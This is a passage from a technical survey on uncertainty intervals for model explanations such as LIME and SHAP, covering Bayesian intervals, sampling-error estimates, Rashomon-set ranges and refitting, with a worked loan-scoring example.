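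A bar spanning several scores is misleading when the scores have different targets. Payment history gets 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the explainer. Each score is exact, and 0.3 is correct only for someone who wants cases with savings to count three times as much as cases without. A bar from 0.2 to 0.4 would wrongly suggest that the truth probably lies near the middle. The small loan's scores of 0.12 with marginal filling-in and 0.18 with conditional filling-in also have different targets. Hwang and colleagues treat even a change of background distribution as a change of target, which explains why their scores from cluster centres could be stable yet far from the full-background scores. Scores with different targets need separate charts, each labelled with the comparison group, filling-in rule or neighbourhood width.

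The two banks' charts would agree, each showing 0.2 for payment history with no error, and an applicant could not learn from either how losing her good history would change the model's output. Running each model once more with only that feature changed would show her that the output becomes 0.3 at the first bank and 0.7 at the second.

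## Intervals for the explanation of one fixed model

The simplest interval for a score reflects only the variation from the explainer's random draws of perturbations or coalitions. The model, the applicant, the background data and the explainer stay the same. An analyst could run the explainer 100 times and measure the spread of the scores, but that would take 100 times as long. Several methods instead estimate the spread from a single run.

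### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

LIME's scores are the coefficients of a linear regression, so standard statistical methods can estimate their uncertainty. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian regression, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the scores before running the model, and combines it with the model's outputs to get an updated distribution, the posterior. The method is called BayesLIME when it uses LIME's weights and BayesSHAP when it uses those of KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a linear model to a sample of coalitions.

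The method assumes that the model's output for a perturbation $z$ arises like this:

$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z'+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\;\frac{\tau^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores, $z'$ lists which features are on, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the model's output and the linear explanation's prediction. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of $\tau^2$ divided by the perturbation's weight, so the curve is narrow for perturbations near the applicant, where LIME is meant to fit well, and wide for distant ones. $\varepsilon$ is misfit, the part of the model's behaviour that the linear explanation cannot reproduce. BayesLIME treats it as if it were random, but it isn't noise in the model, because a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input.

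The priors are

$$\phi\mid\tau^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\tau^2 I),\qquad \tau^2\sim\text{Scaled-Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\;\tau_0^2).$$

The second prior has the same effect as $n_0$ imaginary earlier perturbations with an average squared error of $\tau_0^2$. Slack and colleagues set both numbers to one millionth, so that this prior carries almost no information. They chose these two distributions because the posterior then has an exact formula and takes hardly any extra computing time. After $n$ perturbations it is

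$$\phi\mid\tau^2,\text{data}\sim\mathcal N(\hat\phi,\;\tau^2V),\qquad V=(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^{\top}\Pi y.$$

$Z$ is a table with one row of ones and zeros per perturbation, $\Pi$ holds their weights and $y$ their outputs. The posterior for $\tau^2$ centres on

$$s^2=\frac1n\Bigl[\sum_z\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-\hat\phi^{\top}z'\bigr)^2+\sum_i\hat\phi_i^2\Bigr],$$

which is essentially the average weighted squared error of the fit. To get an interval, the software repeatedly draws a value of $\tau^2$ and then a set of scores from these distributions. The middle 95% of the draws for one feature form its 95% credible interval. If the assumptions hold, the score that LIME would reach with unlimited perturbations lies in that range with a probability of 95%.

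The centre of the posterior, $\hat\phi$, equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score computed with the same weights, so a chart can keep its usual bars and add the intervals around them. The equality holds for versions of LIME and KernelSHAP with a ridge penalty, a term that pulls all coefficients towards zero and appears in the formula as $I$. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the prior on $\phi$, under which scores are typically about as large as the misfit. The penalty has less effect as the number of perturbations grows, but it can matter when there are few.

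The loan example shows how strong this pull can be. We use the same weights and comparison person that gave payment history a LIME score of 0.3 without the penalty. We assume that each of the eight on-off combinations comes up equally often and that the penalty does not apply to the intercept. The formulas give the following results for payment history. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the linear model, with nearby combinations counting more.

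| Perturbations | Score | 95% credible interval | Typical error of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.245 | 0.192 to 0.298 | 0.084 |
| 800 | 0.293 | 0.281 to 0.306 | 0.075 |
| 8,000 | 0.299 | 0.296 to 0.303 | 0.075 |
| 80,000 | 0.300 | 0.299 to 0.301 | 0.075 |

With 80 perturbations, the pull towards zero makes the interval miss 0.300. With more, the interval converges to 0.300, but the error of the linear fit stops falling at 0.075. More perturbations give a more precise estimate of the best-fitting straight line, but they can't remove the error that comes from fitting a straight line to a model that isn't linear. If the applicant lost her good payment history, the model's output would fall by 0.4, which is outside every interval in the table. Slack and colleagues prove the general result that as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty of the scores goes to zero and the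 uncertainty of the error term goes to the bias of the linear model.

For this reason, BayesLIME reports the error term separately. The error's posterior is a Student's $t$ distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, centred on zero with a scale of about $s$. The paper summarises it by the curve's height at zero, written $P(\varepsilon=0)$, and a greater height means a better fit. Despite the notation, this is a density, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. For the loan applicant it settles near 9.8. Because $s^2$ includes the weights, the height also depends on the neighbourhood's width, so it can only rank explanations that use the same weights. Chart readers can more easily interpret the typical error in units of the model's output. In this example, the linear model misses repayment probabilities by about 0.075.

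### How many more perturbations to run

Slack and colleagues turn the formula for the interval round to answer a practical question. After a small first batch of $S$ perturbations, how many more would bring the interval down to a chosen size $W$? They call the answer "perturbations-to-go":

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2}-S.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average weight in the first batch and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 4 comes from treating each feature as on or off with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1/4. The variance of its coefficient is then roughly $s^2$ divided by $\bar\pi n/4$.

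Suppose the first 100 perturbations give an average weighted squared error of 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5. For $W=0.1$, the first term is $0.2/(0.5\times0.0026)$, or about 154. The explainer has already run 100, so it needs about 54 more. For $W=0.05$, the total rises fourfold to about 615, so the explainer needs about 515 more.

The paper describes $W$ as the width of the credible interval, but the derivation in its appendix sets the standard deviation equal to $W/q$, which makes $W$ 1.96 standard deviations, or half the interval's width. An analyst who wants the whole interval to span 0.1 must therefore enter 0.05 and run 515 more perturbations, not 54. The paper also describes $s^2$ as a sum of squared errors, although its formula divides by the number of perturbations. In the example, entering the sum, which is 5, would raise the number of additional perturbations from 54 to about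 15,300.

To test the formula, the researchers took 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, ran 200 perturbations on each and requested six different interval sizes. For the widest interval, the estimated number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 depending on the image, so no single default would have suited them all. For narrower intervals, the estimates went up to 20,000. The resulting intervals were close to the requested sizes.

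### How well the Bayesian intervals performed

The main test measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the right answer. Slack and colleagues trained random forests on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, and on 1,000 German credit applications. They also used one neural network for handwritten digits and another for photographs. For each test case, they computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked whether the intervals contained the scores from 10,000 perturbations, which they treated as the right answer.

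BayesLIME's intervals contained the right answer between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time. BayesSHAP did less well, with rates between 87.9% and 98.4%. (The paper's text gives 89.2% as the lowest rate, but its table shows 87.9% for COMPAS.) On COMPAS, about one BayesSHAP interval in eight missed, when only one in twenty should have. The right answer in this test is the same explainer's score with more perturbations, so the test covers only sampling error, and an explainer could pass it with a linear model that fits badly.

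These coverage rates also depend on the nearly uninformative prior on $\tau^2$. Giving that prior the weight of 100 imaginary perturbations with almost no error lowered BayesLIME's coverage on one digit from 95.7% to 72.2%. With the same weight but large imaginary errors, coverage rose to 100% because the intervals became too wide.

The paper also reports that its explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. To measure stability, the researchers searched the neighbourhood of each of 40 test inputs per dataset for the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP improved on the originals in every comparison except BayesSHAP on the German credit data, where the difference was not significant. But the Bayesian and ordinary scores are the same for the same perturbations and weights, so the gain must come from the focused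 sampling that the Bayesian versions used in this experiment, not from the intervals.

Focused sampling generates a pool of candidate perturbations and, without running the model, computes how uncertain the current explanation's prediction of the model's output is for each one. It then runs the model mostly on the candidates with uncertain predictions. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, the error term settled within a couple of hundred model runs, compared with over 1,000 under random sampling. Focused sampling saves time mainly when the model is slow.

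Finally, 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science took part in a user study. The experimenters generated explanations for 15 digit images, using between 3 and about 3,000 perturbations. For each image they picked one LIME explanation by its ordinary measure of fit and one BayesLIME explanation by $P(\varepsilon=0)$. They then masked the parts of the image that each explanation ranked highest and asked participants to name the digit. Masks from a better explanation should hide more of what people need to recognize the digit. Participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's masks and 25.7% with LIME's. The paper reports a standard error of 0.003 for each rate and a p-value of 0.028. These figures are inconsistent, because a difference of 0.05 with standard errors that small would give a far lower p-value.

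This study compared two ways of choosing an explanation. Participants saw masked digits but no intervals, so the study provides no evidence about whether people understand intervals around scores, trust them appropriately or make better decisions with them.

### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

BayesSHAP infers the sampling error from the misfit. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) estimates it more directly, from the differences between parts of the same run. KernelSHAP's regression uses two averages over the sampled coalitions. One is how often features appear together, and the other is the model's output when each feature is present. Both averages vary with the sample, and the way the scores depend on them makes it hard to derive a formula for the scores' variance.

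The first average has a known exact value, so Covert and Lee built a version of KernelSHAP that uses it. This version is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average, and its variance has a simple formula. On four datasets, however, it needed 24 to about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy. An additive model, in which each feature contributes separately, shows why. The original method fits such a model without error, so it recovers the exact scores from any sample with enough different coalitions, as *Shapley Values* (2025) also shows. In the unbiased version, the second average still fluctuates, with nothing to offset it. Over 250 runs on a census income case, the original method's bias was negligible, so Covert and Lee recommend keeping the original.

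Their variance estimate for the original splits the sample into batches. Suppose KernelSHAP draws 10,000 coalitions and also computes a separate set of scores from each batch of 500. If the 20 estimates of one score have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation of the final score is about

$$0.02\times\sqrt{500/10{,}000}=0.0045,$$

and a 95% interval extends about 0.009 to either side. The calculation assumes that the variance falls in proportion to the sample size. Covert and Lee could not prove this for the original KernelSHAP, but it held in their experiments.

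They propose sampling until the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If that gap is 0.2 in the example, the target is 0.002. If the current 0.0045 is the largest standard deviation, it is about 2.24 times the target, so the run needs five times as many coalitions, or 50,000. In tests, such forecasts tended to be too high at first and became more accurate as the run went on. Because the rule limits error relative to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, two features with nearly equal scores can still be in the wrong order when sampling stops.

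Covert and Lee also found a way to make the intervals narrower. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a coalition, it also evaluates the coalition of all the other features. This paired sampling reached the same accuracy about nine times as fast on average. Their experiments did not measure how often the intervals contained the exact scores.

A more recent check of this kind, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026), examines the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing many new samples from the coalitions already evaluated and recomputing the scores for each. Five features have only 32 coalitions, and once the explainer has evaluated all of them, the sampling error is zero. The usual bootstrap still estimates a nonzero error because it treats the supply of coalitions as infinite.

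Aanes proposes a bootstrap that accounts for the finite number of possible coalitions. It omits some of the sampled coalitions, counts an equal number twice and counts the rest once. If the explainer has evaluated 20 of 40 coalitions, the bootstrap omits five, doubles five and keeps ten. As the share evaluated rises, it omits and doubles fewer coalitions. At 100% it omits and doubles none, so the estimated error is zero.

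Aanes ran each explainer 300 times on life expectancy data and compared the actual spread of the scores with the bootstrap's average estimate of it. With 16 features and 402 of the 65,536 coalitions, the bootstrap built into the R package *shapr* gave standard deviations that were too small for most features, while the new bootstrap came close to the actual spread. With five features and 16 of the 32 coalitions, *shapr*'s estimates were sometimes slightly too large and the new ones slightly too small. A developer who draws error bars from *shapr*'s bootstrap may therefore make them too short when there are many features and sampling is necessary. Aanes compared only standard deviations, not the coverage of intervals, which also depends on the shape of the distribution.

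### Enough perturbations to settle a ranking

Many users look only at which features come first. LIME usually selects the features to display one at a time, adding whichever correlates most strongly with what the explanation has not yet accounted for. When two features are nearly tied, the next run can select the other one. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adds a hypothesis test at each step.

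Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates, and $\hat v/n$ the estimated variance of their difference after $n$ perturbations. The test accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>q_\alpha\sqrt{2\hat v/n},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a 5% risk of error. The 2 appears because the test concerns what would happen in a second run, which would have a sampling error of its own. If the lead is too small, S-LIME computes its p-value $p$ and starts again with

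$$n'=n\left(\frac{q_\alpha}{q_p}\right)^2$$

perturbations. For example, a p-value of 0.2 after 1,000 perturbations corresponds to $q_p=0.84$, so S-LIME would generate about 3,800.

The Jaccard index measures agreement between runs as the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. In one breast cancer case, 20 runs of LIME with 1,000 perturbations had an average index of 0.61 for the top feature and 0.59 for the top five. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 perturbations, reached 1.0 and 0.85. The difference was larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 time points). For two patients, LIME's index for the top five was 0.26 and 0.18, and S-LIME's was 1.0 and 0.78. S-LIME could use up to 100 times as many perturbations as LIME on the sepsis model, so these results show the benefit of a larger sample, which S-LIME's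 test allocates where it is needed.

S-LIME needs a limit on perturbations because two features can have exactly the same LIME score, as payment history and savings do in the loan example. No sample size would show that one ranks above the other, so S-LIME would usually keep adding perturbations until it reached the limit and then pick one by chance. A chart that showed them as tied would be more accurate. Zhou and colleagues note that their method controls only sampling variation, and warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a network that processes data over time.

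Mathematical bounds on the number of perturbations LIME needs are much less useful in practice than these estimates. A theorem in *GLIME* (2023) guarantees any chosen accuracy, but the number of perturbations in the guarantee grows at least sixteenfold with each additional feature. It also grows with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. This factor rises from about 55 to almost 9 million when the width falls from 1 to 0.5. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of image parts, and notes that it gives poor control when there are many parts or the neighbourhood is narrow. Both bounds are sufficient even in the worst case, and typical cases need far fewer perturbations. The theorems do show that LIME's scores settle on fixed values, but those values are the coefficients of the best linear fit,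 which may still be a poor fit.

### What Leverage SHAP guarantees

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) prove a much more practical bound for Shapley values. Their method, Leverage SHAP, changes how often KernelSHAP draws coalitions of each size. With 16 features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions of one feature about four times as often as coalitions of eight. Leverage SHAP first picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. Each coalition's chance of being drawn is then proportional to its leverage score, a standard measure of how much one row of data can influence a regression. Computing these scores would normally require processing every coalition, which sampling is meant to avoid, but Musco and Witter found a formula that depends only on the coalition's size.

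The number of coalitions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features, although the number of possible coalitions doubles with each one. With high probability, the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ then satisfy

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the total squared error over all features, and $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared exact scores. More samples make $\epsilon$ smaller. The number $\gamma$ measures how badly a linear model with the exact Shapley values as coefficients fits the coalition outputs. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the total squared error is at most 5% of the sum of the squared exact scores, so the error is at most about 22% of the scores' overall size.

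The bound connects sampling error with misfit. When the coalition outputs are additive, $\gamma$ is zero and so is the error. When features interact strongly, $\gamma$ is large and the same number of samples gives worse estimates, which Musco and Witter confirmed in experiments. But developers can't turn the bound into an error bar for one feature, because it covers all the scores together, leaves out constants, and includes a $\gamma$ that can be computed exactly only by evaluating every coalition. An interval from batches or a bootstrap has weaker mathematical backing, but it gives each feature its own error bar.

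Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, using tree-based models because exact Shapley values are available for them. With ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error on a dataset about communities was 11.8% of the squared scores for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Over all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised version. The proof does not strictly cover the released program, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance. Musco and Witter note that later work also proved guarantees for ordinary KernelSHAP.

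*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a newer estimator that approximates the coalition outputs with a tree-based model, which can represent interactions. When that model fits well and the sample is large, the error can be several orders of magnitude lower than Leverage SHAP's. The method still estimates the same Shapley values, so it shortens the sampling interval but doesn't make the scores better at describing how the features interact.

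### Exact scores without an interval

Explanations of decision trees, and of models built from many of them, may not need a sampling interval. An algorithm called Tree SHAP computes Shapley values from the branches of the trees, without sampling coalitions. The scores therefore have no sampling error, and running the algorithm again with the same model, input and background data gives the same scores.

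An explanation can still misfit the model when its scores are exact. The loan model is simple enough to write as a decision tree, and we can compute the applicant's exact scores using all four background people. But if we predict the output for each coalition by adding its features' scores to the base value, four of the eight predictions are off by 0.10.

Exact calculation also doesn't settle which background data to use. When the background rows are a random sample from a larger group that the bank has chosen, an interval does make sense, and it is easy to compute because the score is an average over rows. Suppose people like A, B, C and D are equally common in that group. Payment history's score against a single person is then equally likely to be 0.00, 0.20, 0.20 or 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.14. With 100 randomly chosen rows, the average has a standard error of 0.014, so a 95%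 interval is the average plus or minus about 0.03. Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals for the bicycle model measure this kind of variation. The intervals from BayesSHAP and from Covert and Lee's batches don't include this variation when every coalition uses the same background rows.

Tree SHAP does not remove uncertainty from possible errors in the applicant's file or from the bank's choice of model. The bank's two possible loan models give the small loan different scores even when the calculation is exact, and an interval that accounts for this difference requires training more than one model.

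## Intervals that allow for other models and other data

Suppose that, in the bank's training data, everyone with a good payment history also has savings, and nobody else does. Then $P$ and $S$ are always equal, and three different models make the same prediction for every person in the data. The table gives the applicant's exact Shapley values under each model, with $(0,0,0)$ as the comparison person.

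| Model | Payment history | Savings | Small loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1+0.4PS+0.2L$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $0.1+0.4P+0.2L$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $0.1+0.4S+0.2L$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

BayesSHAP and similar methods keep the model fixed, so their intervals would narrow around the values in one row of this table and would not reflect the other two rows. Data on more borrowers of the same kind would not help either, because the models' predictions differ only for people who have one of the two advantages without the other, and the data contain no such people.

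The other rows matter to a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers, but not to an auditor of the bank's own model. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) calls the researcher's aim scientific inquiry and the auditor's aim model auditing. It lists genomics, economics and materials research among the fields that already use explanations for scientific inquiry. Researchers usually pick the single best-fitting model and treat its explanation as a description of the process behind the data.

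### The range of scores among equally good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a direct remedy in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019). They report the smallest and the largest importance that a feature has in any model with acceptable performance, and call this range model class reliance. Their measure of importance is the rise in a model's prediction error when its user shuffles the feature's values, but the idea carries over to Shapley values. Let $F$ be the class of models under consideration, $L(f)$ the error of model $f$, and $\epsilon$ the extra error that the analyst will tolerate compared with a reference model. The range for feature $i$ is then

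$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in R}\phi_i(f),\;\max_{f\in R}\phi_i(f)\Bigr],\qquad R=\{f\in F:\;L(f)\le L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}.$$

$R$ is the Rashomon set. The data and the tolerance stay fixed, and the range covers every model in the set, including models that a training algorithm would be unlikely to find. The range has no probability attached.

In the loan example, the data are fixed, and the range of scores for payment history depends only on which models the bank considers reasonable enough to include in $F$. The additive models $0.1+aP+(0.4-a)S+0.2L$ all make the same predictions on the training data. If the bank requires that neither a good payment history nor savings lower the predicted probability of repayment, $a$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does the score for payment history. If it requires only that every output be a valid probability, the range grows to between −0.1 and 0.5. If it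 also lets payment history and savings interact, the score can lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6.

Separate ranges for each feature can also mislead. With the strictest of these three classes, the scores for payment history and savings each range from 0 to 0.4. Because both ranges include zero, a reader might think that neither feature may matter, yet the two scores add up to 0.4 in every model. If the bank scored the two as one combined feature, the score would always be 0.4.

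### Refitting the model many times

Finding the extremes in a large class of models is difficult, so it is simpler to train the model repeatedly and record how the scores vary. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, a 2021 workshop paper by Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, describes an anonymised real case that led them to this approach. A data scientist at an insurer had trained several random forests on different subsets of 500 features to predict motor claims. All performed about equally well in cross-validation. SHAP scores showed that some relied heavily on driving history, and that for some drivers past accidents lowered the predicted risk. She and a colleague who knew the field found this implausible, discarded those models and deployed one without driving history.

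The deployed model rated a higher share of new customers as low risk, which left the underwriters with more cases to assess by hand, and she had to withdraw it early. She had used the scores to choose between equally good models without checking how uncertain the predictions behind those scores were.

Shaikhina and colleagues propose computing each feature's score in every refitted model and reporting the mean and variance. In their experiments, each refit started from different random settings and used a different part of the training data, but the type of model and training procedure stayed the same. They also prove that the mean of the Shapley values over several models equals the Shapley values of the averaged model. Averaging the three loan models therefore gives a fourth model in which each feature's score is exactly 0.2, but these averaged scores don't show that a feature could have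 scored 0 or 0.4.

They tested boosted decision trees and neural networks on census incomes, criminal defendants and breast cancer diagnoses, and compared ordinary cases with cases where the refitted models disagreed unusually strongly about the prediction. For the trees trained on the census data, the variance of the exact Shapley value for age was 0.00014 in the ordinary cases and 0.00085 in the disputed ones (standard deviations of about 0.012 and 0.029). The variance was also higher in the disputed cases for the other 11 features. For SmoothGrad, applied to the neural networks, however, the variance was higher for six features and lower for six.

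Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that existing explainers are unreliable when the prediction is uncertain, and recommend showing the uncertainty of the scores in such cases. Some of their other evidence is weak. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's score and the change in output when they hid that feature. On the census data, this correlation averaged about zero for every explainer in both groups, so a drop from 0.00 to −0.01 is little evidence of how uncertainty affects an explanation. Scores can also be uncertain when models agree on the prediction. All three loan models give the applicant 0.7, but her score for payment history still ranges from 0 to 0.4.

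The spread also depends on how the analyst refits the model. In the census experiments, training more than about 60 models made little difference to the estimated variance. The share of the data that each model received mattered more, and for most features the estimates settled once it exceeded about half. Refitting also finds only the models that the training procedure tends to produce. A procedure that always uses the first of two identical columns would return the payment history model every time, with a score of 0.4 and no spread, although the savings model fits equally well.

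### Uncertainty sets for the best model's explanation

Marx and colleagues define $f^*$ as the model in the class with the lowest expected error over the whole population, which nobody can observe. If the class includes a model that gives the true probabilities, $f^*$ is that model. A scientist wants to know $\phi(f^*)$, the explanation of $f^*$, so they give three ways to construct sets that contain it with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

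The frequentist construction assumes that the class of models is simple enough for training error to be a good guide to population error. More exactly, with a probability of at least 95%, the two differ by no more than $\epsilon$ for every model in the class at once. Write $L_n$ for training error, $L$ for population error and $\hat f$ for the model with the lowest training error. Then

$$L_n(f^*)\;\le\;L(f^*)+\epsilon\;\le\;L(\hat f)+\epsilon\;\le\;L_n(\hat f)+2\epsilon.$$

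The middle step holds because $f^*$ has the lowest population error. If the best training error is 0.20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the analyst keeps every model with a training error of up to 0.22 and takes the range of their scores. This method resembles model class reliance, except that the tolerance comes from a guarantee instead of the analyst's judgement.

To find the ends of the range, the software trains models to have both a low error and a low score for the feature, varying the weight given to each aim. It keeps the lowest score among the models whose error stays within the tolerance, then repeats the search for the highest score. If the search misses the most extreme models, the interval is too narrow and the guarantee no longer holds.

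The Bayesian construction needs a prior over models and a way to draw models from the posterior. The analyst draws many models, computes the scores of each and cuts off the extremes. With 100 draws, a 95% interval runs from the 2nd to the 99th percentile, slightly wider than the usual 2.5th to 97.5th, to allow for the limited number of draws.

Drawing from the posterior exactly is too expensive for most neural networks. The third construction needs only the prior. It borrows from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set the width of an interval. The explainer's past errors are unknown, because nobody knows the right explanation of a real dataset, so the method simulates datasets for which the right explanation is known:

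1. Draw a model at random from the prior and compute its explanation.
2. Let that model generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Train a model on the simulated outcomes and compute its explanation too.
4. Record the distance between the two explanations.

After 100 rounds, the 96th smallest distance becomes the margin on either side of the score from the real data. The guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian one because it holds on average over datasets that the prior might produce, not for the dataset at hand. The margin doesn't depend on the real outcomes, since every simulated round replaces them.

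Marx and colleagues tested the three constructions on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 true linear models, generated 100 data points from each, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true scores. For comparison, they computed naive intervals from the spread of scores over 100 refitted linear models.

| Method | Share of intervals containing the true score | Average width |
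|---|---|---|
| Spread over refitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal, correct prior | 96% | 1.05 |
| Bayesian, prior with wrong mean | 75% | 0.86 |
| Conformal, prior with wrong mean | 99% | 1.06 |

The refitted models did badly even though the test favoured them, since both the models and the true relationship were linear. In an illustration with similar data, where only the first of the two correlated features mattered, the refits consistently underestimated its importance. Refits tend to err in the same direction because they are fitted to parts of one dataset and share its peculiarities, and because the fitting method, ridge regression, tends to spread weight over features that are nearly the same. If an analyst labels the spread of the refits a 95% interval, that interval could be wrong about half the time.

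The frequentist intervals always contained the true value, but they were about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones. Each coverage rate comes from only 300 intervals (three for each true model), so the gap between 95% and 96% could easily be due to chance, but the fall to 75% is too large to be. For that result, Marx and colleagues had drawn the true coefficients around 1, while the Bayesian method assumed that they centred on 0. When two features are nearly identical, the data contain little information about how to divide the credit between them, so the division depends largely on the prior. In the loan data, where payment history and savings always match, it would depend entirely on the prior.

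Nobody can check coverage on real data, because the true scores are unknown. Marx and colleagues applied the conformal method to neural networks on eight regression datasets. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight had large scores with little uncertainty for predicting fuel consumption. On a protein dataset, Marx and colleagues could not draw any meaningful conclusion about which features mattered more. In a test with handwritten digits, the uncertainty of the pixel scores fell quickly as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 images, and was negligible at 10,000. All these results depend on the prior, which is hard to choose for a network because few people have views about the likely values of its weights. Marx and colleagues also warn that even a perfect explanation of the true model would not in general reveal causes.

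### Rankings that every model shares

A user who needs only a ranking can check which parts of it hold across models. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, propose keeping a statement such as "income matters more than age" only if every good model supports it. Model class reliance gives the highest and lowest importance of each feature separately, whereas this method compares pairs of features within each model. The two methods can give different results. If one feature scores 2 in one model and 10 in another, and a second scores 1 and 9, their ranges overlap almost completely, but the first ranks higher in both models.

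The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of features unranked. Formally, feature $i$ ranks below feature $j$ if

$$\max\,\lvert I_i^{(k)}\rvert\;\le\;\min\,\lvert I_j^{(k)}\rvert\quad\text{for every model }k,$$

where $I_i^{(k)}$ is a confidence interval for the score of feature $i$ in model $k$. The interval allows for the explainer's sampling error, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the score counts, not its sign. Because the method makes so many comparisons, the intervals have to be much stricter than usual. With 20 features, they extend about 4.7 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. Adding another model can remove a statement from the partial order but never reverse it. A ranking by average scores lacks this protection.

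Laberge and colleagues trained about 1,000 neural networks on each of two datasets, varying only the random starting values and the random order of the training examples. They kept the networks that predicted better than a random forest. For house prices, they used Integrated Gradients to explain the predicted price of the most expensive house in the test set, with 20 features and 1,115 networks. A complete ranking of 20 features contains 190 pairwise comparisons, of which 34 remained.

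First-floor area ranked above every other feature in every network, even though its score varied the most in dollars. The house's overall quality ranked above 13 features. The lack of a second floor had the third-largest average score, a deduction of about $17,000, but no other feature ranked below it in every network.

In the other experiment, 988 networks predicted bicycle rentals, and Laberge and colleagues used SHAP to explain an unusually quiet rush hour. Low humidity had the largest average score and seemed to account for a drop of about 100 rentals. This is odd because people prefer to cycle in dry weather, and the networks did not agree on whether humidity ranked above or below any other feature. All the networks agreed on only 4 of 21 statements. In both experiments, the average ranking included every statement the networks agreed on, along with many that some networks contradicted.

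The method's main drawback is computing time. On the housing data, a single network's ranking contained about 145 statements that did not hold for later networks, and reducing that number below 30 took up to 128 networks. The method is also sensitive to outliers, because a statement is removed if it fails for even one network. The threshold for including networks therefore strongly affects the result, and Laberge and colleagues leave open what it should be.

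Their setup probably also understates the disagreement. The researchers trained all the networks on the same data with the same settings, and before training on the house prices they removed features with a correlation above 0.8. In the loan data, that step would have removed either payment history or savings, so the models could not have differed in which of the two they relied on. If both stay in, no pairwise statement holds across all three loan models. Payment history ranks above the small loan in one model, below it in another and level with it in the third.

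### Confidence intervals for global scores

Researchers often use global SHAP scores to decide which features to keep, so sampling error matters even to someone with no interest in a particular model. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the mean of the absolute local scores, which is the usual global score, and for the mean of the squared local scores. Both intervals are for the scores of the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for people with each combination of features. The method would use the bank's fitted model only to estimate these scores, so the intervals do not suit an audit of that model.

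Averaging the absolute SHAP scores from a fitted model and attaching the usual standard error does not generally give a valid interval, because errors in the model carry over to the average. Suppose a feature has no effect on anyone, but the fitted model gives half the people a score of 0.05 and the other half −0.05. The mean absolute score is then 0.05 instead of 0, and adding more people to the average would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The usual interval is valid only if the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of data points $n$ grows, which is generally impossible.

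Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms to the average. One offsets errors in the estimated SHAP scores, and the other uses the differences between actual outcomes and the model's predictions to offset errors in the model. With these corrections, small errors in either estimate have, to a first approximation, no effect on the result. For the mean squared score, it is then enough that the error in the estimated SHAP scores shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and that the other estimates meet similar conditions. Ignoring constants, this means an error below about 0.1 at 10,000 data points, instead of 0.01.

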